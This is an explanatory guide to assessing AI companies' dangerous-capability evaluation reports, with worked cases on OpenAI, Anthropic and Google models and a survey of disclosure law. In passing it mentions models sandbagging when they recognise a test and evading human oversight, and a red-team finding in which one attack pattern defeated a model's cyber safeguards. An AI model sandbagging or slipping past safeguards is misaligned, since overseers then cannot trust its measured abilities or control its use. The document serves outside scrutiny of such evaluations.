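# How to judge an AI developer's published dangerous-capability evaluations from outside

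## What these reports are and why they are hard to assess

A dangerous-capability evaluation, or eval, tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person do so. The companies that build the most capable models run many evals around the time of a release and publish an account of the results. This eval report is usually part of a longer document called a system card, model card, safety report or risk report. Companies rely on the results when they tell the public that a model is safe enough to release, so people outside the companies have good reason to check them.

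METR, a nonprofit that also tests models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common threat models were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. A threat model is a stated account of who would cause which harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would help. Automated research is on the list because models that work at the level of expert AI researchers could speed up AI development, and with it the arrival of other dangerous abilities.

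### What the tests look like

Individual test items are often mundane. The three below are invented and harmless, but typical in form.

A biology item might read: "A student copies a stretch of DNA by polymerase chain reaction, a routine laboratory method. No copied DNA shows up in any tube, including the control that should always work. What should the student check first?" A good answer points to something all the tubes shared, such as a missing enzyme or a faulty heating cycle. That answer is harmless by itself, but developers ask such questions because a person trying to produce a pathogen would also run into failed experiments, and a model that can diagnose a failure from a description supplies some of the experience that the person lacks.

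In a cybersecurity test, testers build a practice web server and put a short secret string in a file that visitors should not be able to open. The model gets a command line and a time limit, and it passes if it returns the string. Security professionals train on the same kind of exercise, which they call capture-the-flag.

To test AI research ability, testers might give the model one graphics processor and eight hours to make a working program train a small image classifier faster without losing accuracy. They then compare the speed-up with what human engineers achieve in the same time.

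A developer's eval suite is the set of tests it uses for one or more dangers. A suite can hold thousands of short questions, a handful of long tasks, or an uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without the model's help. System cards mix these tests with other material. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some evaluations probe what a system can do, others look for bad behavior such as lying, and others examine the company's safety procedures. A low rate of lying is no evidence that a model would be useless to an attacker.

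### From a score to a decision

Scores matter because companies have tied consequences to them. Several AI companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, and METR counted twelve in December 2025. Under a typical policy, the company writes a threat model and derives from it a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. The company then runs its eval suite and judges whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must protect the model better against theft and restrict what users can get from it. Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

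OpenAI's policy, in the version METR quotes, has two levels. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it meaningfully helps novices (people with only a basic technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A model can reach the "Critical" threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, also contains a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's potential to evade human oversight.

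These thresholds are written in words, but most evals produce numbers, so somebody inside the company has to decide whether a percentage on a set of laboratory questions amounts to "meaningful help to novices". A developer may offer a result as rule-out evidence, meaning proof that the model lacks a dangerous capability because it failed at tasks that any real attack would require. Or it may offer rule-in evidence, which proves that the model has the capability. Much of what developers published in 2026 falls between the two. For example, OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Such a statement means that the company no longer has good enough evidence to deny that the model has the capability, but is not asserting that it does.

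The policies seem to bind these judgments only loosely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, as the study acknowledges, and the scores measure what companies wrote down rather than what they do. The study also found the commitments so vague that an outsider has trouble predicting what a company will decide, or telling afterwards whether it kept its word.

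### Who writes the reports, and when

The developer writes these reports. In-house teams run most of the tests, outside evaluators contribute some, and the company decides what goes into the final text. Companies customarily publish the report on the day they release the model, but they have not always done so. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently violating promises to governments, including a commitment at the May 2024 Seoul AI summit to disclose models' capabilities and the outcomes of risk assessments. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the card came weeks after the release and that an AI governance expert called it "meager".

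It has also become harder to say when a model was released. *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, from The Indian Express, reports that Google introduced the model on September 30, 2026, and gave it first to a group of trusted cyber defenders. General release followed on October 13. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of these documents, also lists October 13 beside Argon. The index gives the date of each card's latest update, so a reader who wants to hold a company to what it said at launch should save a copy then.

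Google's reporting has grown a great deal since the Gemini 2.5 episode. By November 2025 the company was issuing a separate document on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It describes a framework with four risk domains (weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation) and an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. For Argon, Google added three assessments: how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind, how likely people are to lose control of the models, and what the models tend to do when left to themselves. Google said it added them because capabilities are advancing quickly and managing the risks requires more transparency.

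### Fourteen pages and 217 pages

Argon came with two main documents, a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report. According to Google DeepMind's website, safety reports carry the full results and model cards summarize them, so someone who has only the card has the conclusions without most of the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents on his Substack, thezvi, went through both. He quotes the card as stating that the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, "satisfied required launch thresholds". A reader learns from this that the model passed, but not what passing required. The card's summary of the severe risks is that Google could not rule out various thresholds.

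The long report is far more informative about Google's conclusions. In the executive summary, Google says it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would approach three levels: one for help with high-impact cyberattacks, one for biological information that could contribute to severe harm, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google says it put mitigations in place in response.

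Yet Mowshowitz, who welcomed the length, found the report frustrating. He writes that he often saw scores "where I had no way to tell what they meant", and he thought the table of thresholds was confusing. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, and that the choice always let Argon win. This is the view of one opinionated reader, but he reads these documents closely and regularly. If he cannot interpret a score, a newcomer probably can't either.

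Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long but can still leave a reader short of detail, partly because it covers so many subjects. Going by the table of contents, a reader who wants to know whether Argon could help someone make a biological weapon has about twelve pages to work with, the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only about five of these cover the test against the main threshold, though separate headings for the threat model, outside testing and deliberate underperformance by the model make each topic easy to find. Cybersecurity takes about seven pages and harmful manipulation about fifteen. All the assessments of misuse together fill some 34 pages, less than a sixth of the report, and the rest deals with matters such as training, safeguards, monitoring, loss of control and alignment.

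### Why outsiders struggle

Length, then, is a poor guide to how well an outsider can check a report. Several other things make the job hard.

The developer designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results, and also earns money from releasing the model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting evals, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests and Merck's obscuring of data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx. They don't accuse any AI company of similar conduct, but they think AI developers have the same opportunity for it.

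Many tests are private, so outsiders cannot inspect the questions or run them on another model. Developers may also modify public tests before reporting results. For example, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA, a published set of problems about laboratory protocols, into open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it also made OpenAI's scores difficult to compare with anyone else's.

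Some details are dangerous to publish because a malicious reader could learn from them, as with a model answer to a hard question about a pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show such details to an independent party and publish an attestation, in which that party confirms that it has seen the withheld material and states what it concluded.

Release schedules leave outside evaluators little time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra but got four. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

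Evaluation science is young, and researchers told NPR that results from one setting are often a poor guide to others. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and could then underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

Finally, readers rarely learn how scores led to decisions. Mowshowitz sees a trend at all the large developers toward "holistic" assessment, in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall view. He grants that this can work in a company with a strong safety culture. But an overall view gives outside readers little to check.

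Only some of these obstacles reflect badly on the developer. Even a fully candid company would have to withhold some biological information and work with immature methods. But a reader can fairly count undocumented changes to tests, four-day reviews and unexplained decisions against a report, because the company could have done better on each of them.

### What developers must publish

As of December 2026, the law entitles outsiders to less information than the volume of published material might suggest, because much of what developers must report goes to regulators or to their own boards.

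California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is the most useful law for a public reader. It requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to publish a safety framework on their websites and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, these developers must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Because the report only has to summarize the assessments, it can comply with the law and still leave out most of what a skeptical reader would want. Developers may also redact trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety. They send assessments of the risks from their internal use of models to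 the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

In the European Union, developers report mainly to the regulator. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must define risk tiers by measurable model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They send their frameworks, and a report on each model, to the AI Office, which is the EU's regulator for these models. They publish summarized versions only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office may therefore have a much fuller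 account of a model than the public can read.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has not yet affected any evaluation report.

At the federal level there are only promises. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, but gives the public nothing to read. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the order's explicit disclaimer of any mandatory licensing. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord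 Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish what the board receives or any other report.

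The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord contains no penalties, and as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) observes, it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. These gaps leave it unclear whether the audits will help an outside reader, and the independence of such evaluators is a further difficulty.

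### Five questions, in order

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence: "The model scored 71% on our internal laboratory troubleshooting test, below our level of concern." A reader can analyze it by asking five questions.

1. What is the company claiming? "Below our level of concern" could mean that the model cannot help a novice, that it cannot help an expert, or only that it has not crossed a line in the company's policy. It also matters whether the decision to release rests on this result or on the safeguards around the model.
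2. What has the company disclosed? A reader needs at least the number of questions, a sample item, the method of grading and the reason why the level of concern lies where it does. Checklists exist for this step.
3. Does the test measure the danger? Written advice about a failed experiment is some distance from success at a laboratory bench, and further still from a weapon.
4. Did the testers draw out the model's best performance? Elicitation is the name for that effort, which includes prompts, tools, extra training, repeated attempts and computing budget. Much depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries during a test. A model with a poor harness may score 71% where a determined user would get 90%.
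5. Can the score be trusted? The grading may be faulty, or the model may have been sandbagging. And 71% means little without a human baseline, the score of people of stated expertise on the same test. If experts average 60%, the same figure becomes alarming. If many models already score near the top, the test has reached saturation and no longer separates a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one.

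Taking the questions in this order saves work. A reader who cannot tell what the company is claiming has nothing to compare the score with, and if the company has not disclosed how it ran the test, an outsider cannot answer the last three questions, even if the test was good.

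## Find the claim and the reasoning that links it to the scores

Developers often word their conclusions so loosely that hardly any evidence could contradict them. In the invented example above, the company could truthfully call any model "below our level of concern" by setting that level high enough. The first step is therefore to rewrite the conclusion as a claim that evidence could disprove.

This usually means filling in what the company left out: who would use the model and for what, whether the safeguards are on, and what the same person could do without the model. The troubleshooting claim might become "A biology graduate who uses this model with its safeguards off is no more likely to produce a working pathogen than a biology graduate with a search engine." An experiment could refute that claim. The company may have meant something weaker, such as that the model would not give a novice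 enough help to build a weapon. If the report doesn't make clear which it meant, a reader cannot tell which scores would count against the claim.

Some thresholds are already close to testable. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, Anthropic concludes that the model does not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works for the company entirely remotely. The company is therefore claiming that Opus 4.6 cannot do some part of that job. This claim could be false, but it is fairly weak, since a model that did nine tenths of the job would still be below the threshold.

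### Which results carry the claim

Eval reports contain many more results than the decision rests on. Words such as "primarily", "key indicators" and "rule-out" usually mark the ones that matter. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lists a series of automated AI research tests "for completeness" but says that its determination rests primarily on a survey of its own staff, so the survey is more relevant than the test scores. Anthropic also calls one group of tests "load-bearing", while saying elsewhere in the card that it did not use automated evaluations to rule out the threshold. The "load-bearing" description may be left over from an earlier card. Where such statements conflict, the account of the release decision is the better guide.

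A reader can next look for the result that would have reversed the conclusion, preferably one that the company wrote down beforehand. In an example from the same card, Anthropic gave twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology up to 20 hours to devise novel biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. It had registered in advance that it would be worried by a significant difference between the groups, with at least some participants fully succeeding. The assisted group scored about twice as high, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Readers who disagree with that standard can still see which part of it the model failed to meet.

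Developers also change their thresholds. In another Anthropic trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 failures in the assisted group would have been an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8, explaining that this better reflects the trouble people have in turning a complex protocol into physical work. The assisted group averaged 6.6 failures, which is safely above both thresholds. But if a later model's users averaged three failures, that would be a warning sign only under the old threshold.

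Even a fixed threshold may not bind the company that sets it. Anthropic describes its test thresholds as reference points, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide based on all the evidence. No single score reverses the conclusion in such a system, so readers can at most ask the company to explain what evidence would change its conclusion.

### Capability, safeguards or comparison

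OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim that an evaluation can support. OpenAI wrote the playbook for outside evaluators, but the distinction applies equally well to developers' own reports.

A capability claim is about what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. Testers need to use the strongest credible setup, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, and the report should explain why that setup fairly represents real use. A safeguard claim is about whether filters, monitors and other protections hold against a particular kind of attacker, so testers have to mount the strongest attack that such a person could manage. A claim that one model outperforms another requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and the harnesses must either be shared or come from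 a standard set chosen in advance.

A company can go wrong by using evidence for one kind of claim to support another. If a model scores badly because it refused to answer, the result is evidence about its safeguards, not its abilities. A model that scores lower than its predecessor may still be dangerous, since the predecessor may have been dangerous too.

In the conclusions of its virus protocol trial, Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful to participants than Opus 4.5. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 groups had three days for the task, while the Opus 4.5 groups had four. Anthropic discloses this difference and acknowledges that it may explain some of the gap. The 6.6 average is therefore some evidence of what people can do with Opus 4.6 in three days, but poor evidence that it helps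 less than the older model.

OpenAI leaves out a fourth kind of claim, about what models tend to do of their own accord, because researchers do not yet know how the choice of harness affects such tests.

### When a failed test is reassuring

Most safety claims before mid-2025 were that the model could not do the dangerous thing. Researchers call this an inability argument. In 2024, Luca Righetti, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a rule for when test results support such an argument. The test must be clearly easier than the real task, and the model must clearly fail it.

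The reasoning is the same as for a driving theory exam. Anyone fit to drive can pass it, so a person who fails is not ready to drive. Passing shows much less, because plenty of people who know the rules cannot park. Failing a rally stage would not show that someone is unfit to drive, because many competent drivers would fail it.

We can quantify the asymmetry with an example. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon, and then learns how the model did on one of two hypothetical tests. The reader can use Bayes' rule to update that estimate.

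| Test | A dangerous model passes | A harmless model passes | Belief in danger after a failure | Belief in danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% of the time | 50% of the time | 4% | 45% |
| Hard | 40% of the time | 5% of the time | 21% | 77% |

After a failure on the easy test, for instance, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.05 divided by (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.04. After a failure on the hard test, most of the worry remains, because a dangerous model would often fail it too. A pass on the easy test raises the worry only moderately, because harmless models often pass it.

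Rule-in evidence needs the reverse conditions. The test must be at least as hard as the real task in every respect that could stop an attacker, and the model must clearly pass. Such tests are rare. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti (2024) imagines a company that keeps making its biology tests more difficult. It starts with factual questions, moves on to diagnosing failed experiments, and ends with a study of whether the model can coach laypeople through laboratory exercises. A failure at any stage would be reassuring, but after every pass a skeptic could still point to something missing, such as the steady hand a beginner needs to measure microliters.

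Righetti proposes a large randomized trial in which non-experts try to create a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would get $50,000, a secure laboratory equipped like a garage and perhaps three months. Half would have an AI mentor, and the others could only look things up online. They would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment and learn the manual skills themselves. He concedes that people could still argue about who counts as a non-expert, which virus to choose, and whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough. As a reader of the essay pointed out, the control group is essential. If both groups often succeeded, the trial would show that non-experts can make the virus without an AI mentor. That would be worrying, but restricting the model would do little to help.

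Developers now use this vocabulary too, though with their own cut-offs. On one pair of virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling out its lower biological threshold, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and anything between as a reason to investigate further. It rightly warns that passing a rule-out test doesn't show that a model is dangerous, only that the test can no longer show that it isn't. So if a model passes the easy tests and nobody has run a hard one, the developer can't support either conclusion.

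### A worked case: o1-preview

Righetti applied his rule to o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in September 2024. The tests are long out of date, but OpenAI published enough for an outsider to examine the argument step by step.

OpenAI rated the model "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Under the company's definitions at the time, a medium model meaningfully helped experts create a known threat, while the "high" level, as in the later policy, was about help for novices. OpenAI had made no special commitments for medium models, but a high rating would have blocked the release until safeguards reduced the risk. The company said it chose medium because making such a threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

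That claim is testable. OpenAI was developing a laboratory study that might have tested it, but released the model before the study finished and relied on three multiple-choice tests in the meantime.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Clearly easier than coaching a novice? | Did the model clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | About 79%, with Google | Yes | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1% | No score given | Hard to say without sample questions | Impossible to tell |
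| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 60%, with specialist software | No | Yes, in the setup used |

ProtocolQA presents laboratory protocols into which the test's creators have introduced mistakes or gaps, and the model must identify what is wrong. Righetti thought it sat at the easier end of laboratory skill, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence for OpenAI's claim. OpenAI's main graph showed 74.5% for a near-final version, against 57% for the older GPT-4o, and the text gave 81% for the final model. OpenAI gave no human score, but the test's creators had published one of about 79% for experts who could search the internet. The final model therefore did about as well as the experts on a test that was supposed to show its limits, although it was unclear whether o1-preview had been able to search.

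The biosecurity consultancy Gryphon built the second test around details that published papers leave out and that people outside the field would struggle to find. OpenAI wrote that o1-preview "non-trivially outperformed" GPT-4o, but the graph showed 69.1% against 66.7%, which Righetti considered a pretty trivial gain. The bigger problem was that there was no expert score for comparison. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a model that is marked wrong on nearly a third of the questions falls short of experts, because difficult multiple-choice tests often have disputed answer keys. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 74% of the questions had uncontroversially correct answers. If Gryphon's test had similar flaws, 69% might already have been expert level. An average can also hide a very high score on one pathogen and a low one on another.

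Only Cloning Scenarios showed a visible gap between the model and experts. Its questions concern multi-step plans for joining and copying pieces of DNA, and experts typically need 10 to 60 minutes for each. The model's 39.4% was about halfway between the experts' 60% and the 20% expected from guessing, although with only 41 questions the figure is imprecise. This test also had the weakest link to the claim. It was designed to test whether models could assist professional biologists with new research. Some viruses may require easier cloning than these questions involve, and some weapons require none, so a model could fail this test and still greatly help a novice.

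The setup may also have held the model back. Experts break such problems into parts and use DNA software, while o1-preview had to answer in one go without it. US government testers later gave the model such tools and found no clear effect on this test, which counts somewhat in OpenAI's favor. But earlier OpenAI results suggested that a person and a model together can do far better than either alone. On one set of long biology questions, novices with GPT-4o scored 50–70% and novices with only the internet scored 20–30%, while OpenAI later reported a score near zero for GPT-4o alone. The comparison with GPT-4o alone is rough because OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading in between.

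Righetti could conclude that the three tests did not establish what OpenAI said they did. He could not conclude that o1-preview was dangerous, and he didn't. Matching experts on ProtocolQA is no proof that a model can coach a beginner at the bench. His verdict was that he could not tell whether the model met the definition of high risk, and he doubted whether OpenAI could. (Open Philanthropy had funded both ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, which he disclosed.)

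### How OpenAI's classifications changed

For a while OpenAI kept its models at medium. Its *Deep research System Card* (February 2025) gives the same rating and the rule that only models at medium or below, after safeguards, could be deployed. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully. By then readers could compare the scores on most of its biology tests with those of human experts, which they couldn't do for Gryphon's test a few months earlier.

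The rating changed in July 2025, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat this product, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as high in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the step precautionary. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) said that releasing the model without extensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". A month later, the *GPT-5* system card gave the same reasoning in almost the same words.

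Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, noted in *ChatGPT Agent*, on his Substack ailabwatch, that the new system performed similarly to o3 and other past models. OpenAI had evidently changed its view of where the burden of proof lay. It had rated o1-preview medium because there was no proof that the model was dangerous, but it rated ChatGPT Agent high because there was no proof that it was safe. The new policy is more cautious and fits the evidence better, but no one could have predicted from the scores alone when OpenAI would adopt it.

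### Strong scores without an explanation

Righetti had examined one model. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reviewed the latest reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found the same gap in nearly all of them. The models often appeared to do well on the dangerous-capability tests, and the companies did not explain why the results still meant that the models were safe.

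OpenAI placed o3 just below its high threshold in biology based on four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI said scores on one test were nearing saturation, and o3 matched or substantially beat the human experts on the other three. These results are worthless as evidence that o3 lacks dangerous capabilities, since it did not fail any of the tests. OpenAI did not explain why they put o3 "on the cusp", or what result would have put it over the threshold. For cybersecurity, OpenAI argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, but did not say what "sufficiently" meant. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access. OpenAI also cited more relevant evidence, which was that its models failed in simulated networks and needed to be given solver code.

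Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" get users past the main bottlenecks on the way to a weapon. A model that usually got them past most of the bottlenecks would also fit that description. The company mentioned open-ended testing by experts but published only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company believed that the model was weaker than an expert, or that it would be safe even if it were stronger. The company's case was better in cybersecurity, where the model's scores were low enough to suggest that it lacked dangerous abilities, even though the company had not stated its thresholds.

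Anthropic said Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and gave it stronger safeguards, but said the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern". It published thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they represented or which tests had determined its conclusions. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds absurd. Anthropic also repeatedly stressed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities, because it could be true even if both models had them.

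Anthropic named two groups of network exercises as its key indicators of cyber capability. In one group, Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of three medium ones, where an earlier model had solved none. In the other, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than that earlier model, which had already passed two of the three exercises. Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities, but it is not obvious how these results support that conclusion.

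Stein-Perlman found another problem by comparing two successive Anthropic reports. In the report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that a set of biology questions was saturated and no longer valid evidence for ruling out a dangerous capability. In the report on the Claude 4 models, it said they were below the threshold on the same test and did not mention its earlier statement. Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation made many of the published scores too low, which would make them weaker evidence for the claims based on them.

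None of the people who commented under the post said they spoke for a developer. The closest thing to a reply came from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity in a separate exchange. He called a complaint about the company's higher thresholds false, saying that the policy specifies them clearly and that Anthropic tested Opus 4 against them before release. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that no thresholds exist, but Stein-Perlman's complaint was about the step from the scores to the threshold, and it would apply even if every threshold were clear.

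One commenter offered a better defence, arguing that current tests do not require a model to remember much over a long period or to keep learning, and that this explains much of the gap between test scores and real usefulness. The commenter concluded that companies are right to set their thresholds high, because a model can beat experts on short questions and still be of little use in a project that lasts for months. Anthropic's own staff lent this some support eight months later, when they complained that Opus 4.6 had trouble keeping track of large codebases and managing week-long tasks. But if the tests are such weak evidence of real danger that good scores do not show a model is dangerous, the company cannot cite them to show that it is safe either. The commenter agreed that Anthropic should have been more open about its reasoning.

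What Stein-Perlman wanted was modest: companies should publish their results, explain how they interpret them and state what would change their minds.

### From inability to safeguards

The companies mostly moved to a different argument rather than filling this gap. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who works on evaluations, had predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Between May and August 2025, the leading companies largely stopped making them in biology. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, lists the models for which the argument changed: Claude Opus 4 in May, ChatGPT Agent in July, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 in August. xAI had released Grok 4 a month before it made the statement. In each case, the developer accepted that the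 model might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons, and said that safeguards made it safe.

Such a claim is true only if people who use the model through the developer's service can't get dangerous help from it, and extremists can't steal its weights, the file of numbers that makes it work. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. The evals discussed so far indicate how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed, but they don't show that either condition is met. A developer that no longer claims its model is incapable of giving dangerous help needs other evidence that both are met.

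In August 2025, Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their filters were robust, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own and xAI had not explained what its "filters" were. He was more skeptical about protection against theft. Anthropic claimed protection against organized cybercriminals, but shortly before its standard was due to apply, it had added an exception that excluded many insiders. He wrote in *ChatGPT Agent* that a claim to have met OpenAI's security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Readers therefore also need to rewrite conclusions about safeguards as statements that could be false. For example, "We have implemented appropriate safeguards" could become "An expert with a week and $10,000 cannot get usable answers to these 50 questions".

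The attacker in that sentence matters a great deal. OpenAI describes in its playbook how the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse. The institute's experts found one attack pattern that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, and built a custom harness to apply it automatically, even in long tasks. If OpenAI had tried only simple prompts, it could have claimed only that the safeguards resist those.

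By 2026 the safeguards argument was common, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is one example. Developers still made inability arguments, but about higher thresholds than before, where the tests are newer and the judgments are harder.

### Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of both developments. Anthropic released it under AI Safety Level 3, its protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons. On the tests for that level, the model met or crossed every threshold except the one for designing DNA that evades screening by companies that make DNA to order. The conclusion that could be false is Anthropic's claim about the next level up, that Opus 4.6 could not substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program or, as described above, fully replace an entry-level researcher.

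Anthropic reached no such conclusion about cybersecurity. Its policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, and the model had saturated all of the company's current cyber tests. Anthropic instead described new safeguards and promised harder tests.

For AI research, Anthropic had built automated tests meant to rule out the higher threshold, and Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one, it had to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up represents about 40 hours of expert work, and the model reached 427-fold with an experimental harness, though only 190-fold with the standard one. On a set of tasks based on the company's own research, it scored 0.612, and any score above 0.6 called for closer scrutiny. It fell short on a few tasks, including the harder part of a compiler-writing exercise. Anthropic rightly concluded that the tests could no longer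 rule out the threshold, without treating them as proof that the model had crossed it.

The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether, with better harnesses and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. In its summary, the company reports that none of the 16 believed this. Its detailed account further on shows that at first 11 said it was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the last two groups, and reports that all five people had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

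Anthropic had decent reasons for asking staff. They use the model on the work in question, and some of the five had given other answers that did not fit with a model able to replace a researcher. Anthropic also deliberately looked beyond its most enthusiastic users. But it did not set in advance how many positive answers would reverse its conclusion. It said only that it would expect "many" for a model over the threshold.

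METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers a later document in which Anthropic relied on the same survey. METR saw the questions and found more serious faults. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have put the chance at 40% and still produced the headline result, whereas a claim of very low risk needs a chance closer to 1%. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that it would help decide whether the model had reached the higher safety level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. One of the five had never directly said that the model was below the threshold, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate.

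METR also questioned the threshold. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while humans only chose the direction of research, progress could accelerate enormously even though the model had not fully automated anyone's job. The modest claim in the restated conclusion could therefore be true even if the risk were not low.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, largely because of its own tests and the months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported such automation. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original risk report alone. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also did not expect the model to be dangerous, but he saw a clear potential for groupthink and professional pressure in a survey of employees. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic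 was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down. In his view, a company whose model passes every test for an ability should either presume that the model has the ability or admit that it needed better tests. Anthropic more or less admitted that it needed better tests, but it released the model before it had them.

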